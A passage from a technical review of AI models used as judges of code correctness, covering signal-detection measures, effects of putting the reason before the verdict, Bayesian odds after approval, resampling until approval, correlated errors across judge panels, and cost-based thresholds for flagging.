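Discrimination rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell for the rest. With 164 pairs, all of these changes are small enough to be chance, and a real but modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. The strongest evidence for a gain comes from GPT-4o on MBPP, where asking for an explanation cut accepted bugs from 19 to 0, raised false rejections from 36% to 74%, and increased discrimination (d′) from 2.1 to 2.5. But a stricter threshold alone would have left only about 1.4 accepted bugs, so finding none is weak evidence that discrimination improved.

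Explanations don't always make a judge stricter. On HumanEval, Mistral Small accepted 15% of the bugs instead of 7% when it had to explain its decisions without offering a fix, and it rejected correct code slightly less often.

The longer prompts may make most judges stricter because a request to explain and repair the code suggests that something is wrong with it. Jin and Chen mention that a prompt can implicitly signal different review criteria. They also suggest that the longer prompts encourage a deeper audit of the code, but this seems less likely. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and here the verdict came first, so the explanation and the fix came too late to inform it.

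The judges' explanations are consistent with verdicts changing without new evidence. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for false rejections cited a logic error, often without an example on which the program would fail, and another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

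Jin and Chen then tried a remedy that brings in new evidence. Whenever a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, a filter ran both versions on tests. If the original program passed, the filter generally overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B's false rejection rate fell from 82% to 27%, while its false acceptance rate rose only from 4.9% to 6.1%. Its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.1, a far larger gain than any change of prompt achieved. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests along with newly generated ones, and the correct programs are reference solutions for those same tests. Running code can therefore improve discrimination, but a team without such good tests should expect a smaller gain.

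### Putting the reason before the verdict

Mahmud tested the order of the output directly, on the 114 pairs of hardware modules in RTLReviewBench. The default prompt asked for the verdict first and a short reason afterwards. The alternative changed two things: the reason came first, and the judge had to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. To separate the two changes, Mahmud ran all four combinations on the three models that had benefited most from the alternative. The table gives d′, with c in brackets, calculated from the published error rates with the same correction as before:

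| Judge | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.80 (−1.12) | 1.47 (−1.02) | 1.66 (−0.40) | 2.19 (−0.24) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.79 (−0.98) | 1.54 (−0.99) | 1.81 (−0.20) | 1.95 (−0.09) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.05 (−0.74) | 2.42 (−0.81) | 2.48 (−0.64) | 2.75 (−0.39) |

The order of reason and verdict affected accuracy more than the instruction to trace the code. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, while tracing after the verdict lowered it by 1 point. The two changes together raised it by 13 points.

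For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, however, moving the reason alone made the judges much less strict but barely changed their discrimination (d′). Being less strict raised their accuracy because both had been rejecting more than half of the correct modules. Their d′ rose only when they also traced the signals, and with 114 pairs even those gains could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10.

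Gemma 4 is the clearest evidence of a real improvement. With both changes, it missed 4 bugs, the same number as before, but its false rejections fell from 44 to 18, a drop much too large to be chance. A more lenient threshold alone cannot explain this, because it would eventually make the judge miss more bugs. This argument doesn't depend on normal distributions or on any correction for zeros.

By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B's false rejections fell from 47 to 33 and its missed bugs rose from 30 to 41, so its d′ hardly changed (from 0.85 to 0.91). Mahmud tested this model only with both changes together. Most of the models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

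A likely mechanism is that a model seldom changes a verdict once it has written it. In 15 responses under the default prompt, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR, the opposite function. The models were able to find the evidence in these cases, but only after giving a verdict. When they gave the reason first, they got all 15 right.

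The two experiments agree more than their main findings suggest. Jin and Chen's judges gave their explanations after the verdict, as did those in Mahmud's "verdict first, with tracing" condition, and in neither case did this improve the judges on average. A team that wants explanations should ask for them before the verdict.

### How well the model fits language models

All the d′ values above assume that a judge weighs a graded amount of evidence. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used a different model for AI judges of trivia answers. In their model, a judge either reaches the right verdict, with probability P_c, or guesses, calling the answer correct with probability P_+. Most judges leaned towards acceptance when unsure, with an estimated P_+ of 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B.

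If a judge worked this way, J would be the right measure of its ability. The judge would flag a faulty item with probability P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+) and a correct one with probability (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+), and the difference, J, is P_c. GPT-4o's J fell from 0.71 to 0.27 on HumanEval, so on this account it lost most of its ability under the longer prompt. Signal detection theory instead attributes almost all of the fall to a change in threshold. The guessing model predicts a straight ROC curve, while signal detection theory, which assumes graded evidence, predicts a bowed one, so deciding between them requires more than the two points available per judge.

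In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the assumption that both distributions have equal spread. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered trivia questions in 168,000 trials. The evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(sensitivity) against z(false rejection rate), or their equivalents for trivia, gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the evidence varied more for correct answers (the "signal" in that study) than for wrong ones.

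With unequal spread, d′ depends on the threshold. If faulty code has the wider distribution and the slope is 0.6, a threshold change that raises a judge's false rejection rate from 10% to 50% would lower d′ by about 0.5. At a slope of 0.66, a change of threshold alone would produce GPT-4o's fall from 2.55 to 2.13. Faulty code plausibly has the wider spread, because bugs range from glaring to nearly invisible, but neither Jin and Chen nor Mahmud measured the slope for code. When the slope, *s*, is known, a better measure is d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) · [z(sensitivity) − *s* · z(false rejection rate)], which equals d′ when *s* is 1.

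In experiments with people, researchers shift the threshold by changing the rewards, which should leave discrimination unchanged. Cacioli found that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not work the same way. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the threshold but also increased the AUC, a measure of discrimination, by 0.07 to 0.15. The increase did not reflect greater knowledge, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature had changed both the answers and the spread of their probabilities.

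Changing the temperature is somewhat less of a problem for a judge of code, because the code stays the same. But if the judge reasons before its verdict, temperature changes that reasoning too. Cacioli's prompt telling models to be cautious also had side effects. It hardly moved the threshold, but it made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and slightly reduced discrimination.

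Stating the base rate came closer to changing only the threshold. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. It tested six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. On average, the statement moved c by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, and d′ did not move in a consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times.

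The size of the shift was unpredictable. When the stated share of AI texts goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would move its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. A sentence such as "one in five of these patches is faulty" may therefore make a judge stricter or more lenient without much effect on discrimination, but it can't be relied on to move the threshold by the right amount. Swapping the order of the two possible answers also moved c by 0.78 on average. Because the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt, a paper that calls a model "strict" should specify the prompt.

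### Getting a curve out of a yes-or-no judge

A yes-or-no verdict gives only one point on the ROC curve. It doesn't show how certain the judge was, or therefore whether a small change of threshold would catch many more faults. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 main conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. From the verdicts alone, it would seem barely able to tell the texts apart, but the probabilities behind them still varied from text to text, and some tracked the correct answers.

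*Auditing the Judge* (2026) recovers such a score from the token probabilities at the point where the verdict appears. It divides the total probability of the tokens that mean "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together. When a judge is asked whether code is correct, 1 minus this score is the evidence of a fault. Sorting the items by that evidence and moving a cut-off down the list gives the whole curve, and the AUC summarises it without choosing a cut-off. To turn the score back into verdicts, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) selects the cut-off on one part of the data and applies it unchanged to another, so that tuning the cut-off does not inflate the measured performance.

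A score based on token probabilities has to be taken at the token where the judge gives its verdict, which is not always the first one. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. In those cases, reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly returned whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changed the result 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge was allowed to finish writing. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the verdict always comes later, so the score can never be taken from the first token.

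Some services don't reveal these probabilities. It is easy to ask the judge to state its confidence instead, but the answer is often a poor substitute. Under Mahmud's default prompt, Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 hardware modules, so its stated confidence is almost useless for ranking them.

Another option is to run the judge several times on the same code and count the flags. With five runs, a team can flag the code if at least one run does, if at least two do, and so on up to all five, which gives five points on a curve. Mahmud drew five samples from each of three models, and 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts. Going from the strictest rule to the most lenient would therefore change only 13 to 16 of the 228 verdicts per model, so the five points would cover only a small part of the curve. GPT-5.4 misjudged 28 modules in all five runs, and changing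 the rule would not correct those errors.

Different prompts produce points much further apart. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval ranged from 26% to 73% across Jin and Chen's three prompts. Those points lie on a single curve only if the prompts don't change how well the judge tells correct code from faulty code, and Gemma 4's improvement shows that some prompts do change this.

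## How far does an approval lower the chance that code is faulty?

An approval multiplies the odds that code is faulty by a factor that depends only on the judge's two error rates. On GitHub patches, GPT-6 Sol has a sensitivity of about 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.78, so its approval roughly halves the odds. If 40% of the patches are faulty, about 25% of the approved ones are. Letting the code generator retry until the judge approves does not make the approval more trustworthy. A second judge usually adds less than one might expect, because AI judges tend to miss the same faults.

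### Updating the odds

The odds of a fault are the chance that the code is faulty divided by the chance that it is correct, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Out of all the code, a share *b*(1 − *s*) is faulty and gets accepted anyway, and a share (1 − *b*)*c* is correct and gets accepted. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds of a fault among accepted code:

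- odds after approval = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*c*]

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The first factor is the odds of a fault before the verdict. The second is the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is the rate at which the judge approves faulty code divided by the rate at which it approves correct code. The likelihood ratio of a flag is *s*/(1 − *c*). A probability equals the odds divided by 1 plus the odds.

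For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.78, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.78 = 0.51 for an approval and 0.60/0.22 = 2.7 for a flag. At a base rate of 40%, the odds after approval are 0.67 × 0.51 = 0.34, a probability of 25%. The same judge gives these results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Faulty share of accepted code | Faulty share of flagged code | Faults accepted per 1,000 changes | False alarms per 1,000 changes |
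|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 92% | 320 | 44 |
| 40% | 25% | 65% | 160 | 132 |
| 10% | 5% | 23% | 40 | 198 |
| 2% | 1% | 5% | 8 | 216 |

Approvals from other judges are worth much more, or less. The next table applies the formula to error rates from the earlier experiments, always starting from a base rate of 40%:

| Judge | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance of a fault after approval | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of a fault after a flag |
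|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware | 0.04 | 2% | 55 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1, hardware | 0.04 | 3% | 1.7 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, completions | 0.06 | 4% | 52 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol, patches | 0.51 | 25% | 2.7 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, patches | 0.73 | 33% | 3.6 | 70% |

GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct hardware modules, yet its approvals lower the chance of a fault nearly as much as those of Claude Haiku 5.5. A judge that rejects most code and almost never misses a fault gives few but reliable approvals, while its rejections are only weak evidence of a fault. The hardware figures are rough, because one judge missed only two faults and the other only four. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts so many faulty patches that its approval hardly changes the odds of a fault, but its rejections are stronger evidence of one than GPT-6 Sol's.

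### When the code generator improves

When a better code generator produces fewer faults, the judge accepts fewer of them, but most of its flags become false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, if the base rate drops from 40% to 10% and the judge's error rates stay the same, accepted faults fall from 160 to 40 and false alarms rise from 132 to 198. At a base rate of 2%, developers would have to check 19 flags to find each real fault.

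With the same error rates, the judge is less useful when faults are rarer. Its approval lowers the chance of a fault by 15 percentage points at a base rate of 40%, by 5 points at 10% and by 1 point at 2%. Its false alarms can also do harm if engineers start to ignore its flags, as Mahmud warns. For 65% of its flags to still be correct at a base rate of 10%, the judge would have to cut its false rejection rate from 22% to under 4% without missing any more faults.

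Li found that judges accept a larger share of failed patches when a more capable agent wrote them, so the number of escaped faults may fall by less than this calculation suggests.

### Trying again until the judge approves

A common way to use a judge is to send rejected code back and have the generator try again. Take one problem on which each try has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.78. On any try:

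- the code is correct and the judge accepts it with probability 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156
- the code is faulty and the judge accepts it with probability 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.320
- the judge rejects the code with probability 0.524

The process reaches try *k* only if the judge has rejected the first *k* − 1 tries, which happens with probability 0.524^(*k* − 1). This factor multiplies both of the accepted outcomes, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Whichever try succeeds, the accepted code is faulty with probability 0.320/0.476, or 67%. More tries only make it more likely that the judge accepts something:

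| Tries allowed | Correct code accepted | Faulty code accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| 2 | 24% | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 0.2% |

With a perfect judge, ten tries would produce a correct accepted solution 89% of the time, but with this judge the rate never exceeds 33%, however many tries are allowed. That is still better than the 20% the generator achieves without a judge, but someone who sees that a patch passed review after several rounds may think it is much safer than it is.

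Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the general formula for the chance of ending up with correct accepted code within *N* tries, which is (*pc*/*A*) × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*]. Here *p* is the chance that a try is correct, *c* is the chance that the judge accepts correct code, *s* is the chance that it rejects faulty code, and *A* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is the chance that it accepts a try. The same formula holds if the generator writes all *N* programs at once and the system picks at random among the accepted ones. Under this scheme, once the judge has accepted one program, generating more costs money without making the chosen program more likely to be correct.

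A judge can reduce the number of problems solved when the generator has only one attempt. Iyengar tested this on 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified with a model that estimates whether a patch is correct. Submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the generator could not try again. With four or more attempts per problem, a fairly strict threshold worked better.

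All of this assumes that each attempt is generated independently, so the formula doesn't cover cases where the judge explains its rejections and the generator revises the code in response. The generator may then repair a real fault, or it may change whatever the judge flagged and leave the fault in place.

### Hard problems and late approvals

The faulty share of accepted code stays constant for one problem, but it can change over a set of problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using tests in place of an AI judge. For short Python tasks, they collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. A solution counted as accepted if it passed the benchmark's original tests, and as correct if it also passed a much larger set of tests. They excluded tasks where the original tests had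 rejected correct solutions, so false acceptance was the only error left.

Accepted solutions from weaker models were faulty more often than those from stronger models. For many of the weaker models, they were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

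Iyengar reanalysed these solutions and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' result because the two analyses use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues divided the number of accepted faulty solutions by the number of accepted solutions, while Iyengar divided it by the number of faulty ones. GPT-4o's faults are harder to catch, but it writes so few faulty solutions that its accepted code is still more reliable than Vicuna-7B's.

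Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted solutions that were faulty rose with the number of tries. They explain this with a model that has two kinds of task. In the version fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that a try is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct solutions and 25% of faulty ones. On the first try, 16% of the accepted solutions are faulty. Most easy tasks have a solution accepted on that try, so 83% of the tasks that go to a second try are hard. Of the solutions accepted on the second try, 42% are faulty, and on the third, 58%.

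Even if computing is free, whether another try is worthwhile then depends on how harmful it is to accept faulty code. Suppose that accepting a correct solution gains 1 point, accepting a faulty one loses 1 point, and accepting nothing scores 0. The second try gains 0.085 points per task from correct solutions and loses 0.061 from faulty ones, so it is worthwhile. The third gains 0.028 and loses 0.039, so the system should stop after two. If accepting a faulty solution loses 2 points, the system should stop after one try. If it loses 10 points, the system should not use this generator at all.

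The experiments gave similarly low limits. When the penalty for a faulty solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With smaller penalties, the best limit for the Code Llama models was much higher, because their share of faulty solutions rose more slowly. The researchers could not explain this difference.

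More tries do not always raise the faulty share, however. Suppose all problems are equally hard, with a 20% chance of correct code per try, but the judge catches every fault on 60% of the problems and none on the rest. Its overall sensitivity is still 0.60. With a specificity of 0.78, the faulty share is 67% with one try and 45% with five. The share falls because, on the problems where the judge catches every fault, the generator often needs several tries to get a solution accepted, but that solution is always correct. A team therefore needs to measure the faulty share at the number of tries it allows.

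### Setting a very strict threshold

If the judge gives a score, a team could require a very high one and keep generating code until some reaches it. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (*ROC-n-reroll*, 2025) proved that how well this works on a given problem depends on one end of the judge's ROC curve.

As the threshold becomes stricter, the judge accepts less and less of both correct and faulty code. Let *R* be the ratio of these two acceptance rates, *c*/(1 − *s*), as both approach zero. If *p* is again the chance that a single try is correct, the chance that the accepted code is correct approaches:

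- *Rp*/(*Rp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, the limit is 33% if *R* is 2, 83% if *R* is 20 and 96% if *R* is 100. On a graph of sensitivity against the false rejection rate, *R* is 1 divided by the slope of the curve at the top right corner, so *R* is high if the curve is nearly flat there. Such accuracy can take many tries. The average number of tries is 1 divided by the share of code that the judge accepts, so if the judge accepts one program in 500, it takes 500 tries on average to get an accepted program.

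The opposite end of the curve determines what happens with a lenient threshold, when the judge rejects only the worst code. Because the two ends can have different shapes, results from a few tries do not predict results from many. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the curve, the same early results are compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. The effect was milder in their experiments on school mathematics problems, where two Qwen3 models of different sizes were equally good judges when the generator had few tries, but their performance diverged as the number of tries grew.

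Final accuracy could be near 0% only if the judge gave its very best scores mainly to faulty code. This is plausible, because the evidence may well vary more widely for faulty code than for correct code. Both extremes of the scale would then consist mostly of faulty code, and the programs that looked cleanest would be those with extremely well-hidden bugs.

Many systems use no threshold and keep the highest-scoring of a fixed number of programs. With two programs, the chance that the chosen one is correct is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × AUC. GPT-6 Sol's error rates on patches imply an AUC of about 0.76 under the equal-spread model. Choosing between two programs would therefore raise the success rate from 20% to 28%, compared with 36% for a perfect judge. As the number of programs grows, the success rate approaches the same limit as with the strict threshold.

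Training a code generator on a judge's verdicts may face a similar limit. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues proved that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best generator produces the same mix of answers as resampling until the judge accepts one. In the example with a 20% chance of correct code per try, 67% of the trained generator's answers to that problem would still be faulty, although the judge would accept all of them.

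### Asking for a second opinion

A second judge could in principle help much more, because likelihood ratios multiply. If two judges each have a likelihood ratio of 0.51 for an approval and both approve, the combined ratio is 0.26, and the chance of a fault falls from 40% to 15%. A third such approval would lower it to 8%.

This calculation is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once we know whether the code is faulty. Faults that the first judge misses must be no harder for the second to catch than other faults, and correct code that the first judge accepts must be no easier for the second to recognize as correct than other correct code. If the second judge instead accepts 80% of the faulty patches that the first one accepted and 90% of the correct ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of only 0.89, and the chance of a fault falls from 25% to 23%.

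When two judges both accept a piece of code, the odds that it is faulty equal the original odds multiplied by the share of faulty code that both accept, divided by the share of correct code that both accept. This rule is exact and does not assume that the judges are independent. A team can measure the two shares directly by running both judges on the same set of labelled code.

Asking the same model again helps very little. In Mahmud's test, 93% to 94% of the hardware modules received the same verdict in all five runs, so taking a majority vote changed accuracy by between −1.3 and 0 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a small gain on a different task, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks. It gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.4% with 16. Averaging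 its scores on three separate criteria worked slightly better than repeating the evaluation, reaching 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for the individual criteria.

Combining judges from different providers did not help much on hardware either. When Mahmud chose three reviewers on one part of the data and tested their majority vote on another, accuracy was 97.4%, the same as for the best single reviewer. The best trio chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%.

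The published counts for two strong reviewers show why a second approval can add little. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one of the 114 faulty modules, and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, including that one. If their errors were independent, the chance of this overlap would be 4 in 114. A team that accepted only modules approved by both would catch the same number of faults as with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, but would reject seven correct modules instead of six.

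The two reviewers' disagreements were more useful. They disagreed on nine of the 228 modules, and their shared verdict was wrong on only two of the other 219. A team could therefore simulate the nine disputed modules and rely on the shared verdict for the rest.

### How much judges' errors overlap

The hardware benchmark has too few missed faults to measure the overlap precisely. Larger studies of AI judges, mostly on text, have found a lot of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Individual judges were right 64% to 72% of the time. If their errors had been related only through the difficulty of the items, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the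 time. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

- *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that equivalent number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Part of the shared error may come from the reference answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

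Other panels have given similar numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members, which shows that correlated judges can still improve on a single judge, but by much less than their number suggests.

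The effective number of votes describes how much an average of the votes varies. It cannot simply replace the number of judges when likelihood ratios are multiplied, because the judges' votes may be correlated to different degrees on faulty and correct code.

A majority vote can make an approval less informative. Iyengar studied eight AI judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the likelihood ratio of an approval rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. On difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and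 raised that of correct answers by 7%, so the extra calls were worth paying for. Voting reinforces the verdict that most judges already give on an item, so it helps only where most of them are right.

Better judges may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards and found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. If this also holds for judges of code, a panel of the strongest models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be common to the whole panel. Running the code is a more promising second check than having another model read it, because it provides a different kind of evidence. However, tests can omit the same unusual inputs that a reader overlooks.

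## How should the costs of missed faults and false alarms set the threshold?

A judge should flag code when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the judge should flag any code with more than a 10% chance of a fault. People disagree about the costs, which often fall on different people. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to raise few false alarms because engineers stop using a noisy tool. Its published figures, like those of other developers, give much more information about the comments a reviewer makes than about the faults it misses.

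### From costs to a threshold

Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, both in the same unit, such as hours of work. A miss costs whatever damage the fault goes on to do. A false alarm costs the time someone spends checking correct code, plus any harm from "fixing" it. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity:

- expected cost per item = *b*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)*F*

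The expected cost per judgment is the sum of two terms. The first is the base rate of faulty code times the false acceptance rate times the cost of a miss. The second is the share of code that is correct times the false rejection rate times the cost of a false alarm.

Now take a single piece of code that has a probability *p* of being faulty. Accepting it costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

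- *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The base rate affects *p*, although it does not appear in this rule. An odd-looking line is less likely to be a fault if the code generator is nearly always right.

On the ROC curve, a small rise in the false rejection rate costs (1 − *b*)*F* per unit, and a small rise in sensitivity saves *bM* per unit. The cheapest point is therefore where the slope of the curve equals:

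- (1 − *b*)*F*/(*bM*)

Where the curve is steeper than this, a stricter threshold catches enough extra faults to pay for the extra false alarms. The table gives the cheapest point for the judge in the example of 1,000 changes (d′ = 2.12), under the equal-spread model:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Sensitivity, base rate 20% | False rejection, base rate 20% | Sensitivity, base rate 5% | False rejection, base rate 5% |
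|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 4% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 93% | 25% | 76% | 8% |
| 50 | 99% | 55% | 94% | 27% |

If the costs stay the same, a judge should become more lenient as the code generator improves.

Common summary measures also imply a cost ratio. Ranking judges by accuracy assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally costly. Ranking them by Youden's index, J, identifies the judge with the lowest expected cost only when *bM* equals (1 − *b*)*F*. At a base rate of 5%, that means a miss must cost 19 times as much as a false alarm.

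### Two hardware reviewers

In RTLReviewBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no faults but rejected 13.2% of the correct modules, compared with 3.5% and 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking. Suppose these sample rates are exact, and each model reviews 1,000 modules:

| Base rate | Extra faults Claude Haiku 5.5 misses | Extra false alarms Gemini 3.8 Flash raises | False alarms per miss avoided |
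|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 108 | 62 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 91 | 13 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 57 | 3 |

At a base rate of 5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash is the cheaper reviewer only if a missed fault costs more than about 62 false alarms. If an engineer needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, a missed fault would have to cause more than 31 hours of work. At a base rate of 50%, that threshold falls to about an hour and a half.

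### When people dispute the costs

Two engineers may never agree on whether a miss costs 10 false alarms or 50, but they may not need to. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, shows which test is best at each possible cost ratio. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, it starts from the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is:

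- net benefit = *s·b* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*w*

Here *w* equals *F*/*M*, the odds at the threshold probability. Net benefit is the saving compared with accepting everything, measured in misses avoided, so accepting everything always scores 0. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to catching 7 faults per 100 items with no false alarms. The table gives the net benefit of three hardware reviewers per 1,000 modules, of which 50 are faulty.

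| Threshold probability | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| 2% | 49 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 47.4 | 43.4 | 19.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 46.4 | 36.1 | −12.9 | −55.6 |

A decision curve plots these numbers against the threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the best choice for engineers who consider a miss anywhere from 9 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 9 times as bad, using GPT-4.1 is worse than having no reviewer, although its J is well above zero. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, make the same distinction between a test's accuracy, which J measures, and its usefulness, which depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

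The comparison with flagging everything matters most for judges that miss many faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The model could read the whole project and run code, but at medium effort it accepted 47% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. The paper estimates that about one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that base rate, 9% of the patches the model approves would be wrong. If a miss costs more than about 10 times as much as a false alarm, the team would do better to have someone check every patch.

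The review itself also costs money. In medicine, Vickers and colleagues subtract a "test harm" from the net benefit to account for the burden of testing. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, raising the effort from low to medium cost $0.41 per extra wrong patch caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. Most of the patches in that sample were wrong. If only 5% were, the same steps would cost about $5 and $28 per extra catch, though the second figure rests on a single patch. Those prices are low compared with an engineer's time, but some AI reviewers cost far more. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), its multi-agent reviewer averages $15 to $25 per review. At $20 per review, if 5% of patches are wrong, even a reviewer that caught every fault would cost $400 per fault.

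### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighed these costs for the reviewer it trained as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They want it to make the comments that maximise:

- P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

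C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment prevents. Verifying a comment has a cost whether or not the comment is right, so even a correct comment can have negative value, for example if it points out a typo in somebody's private research notebook.

Setting the formula to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

- [C(human verification) + C(false alarm)] / [C(saved) + C(false alarm)]

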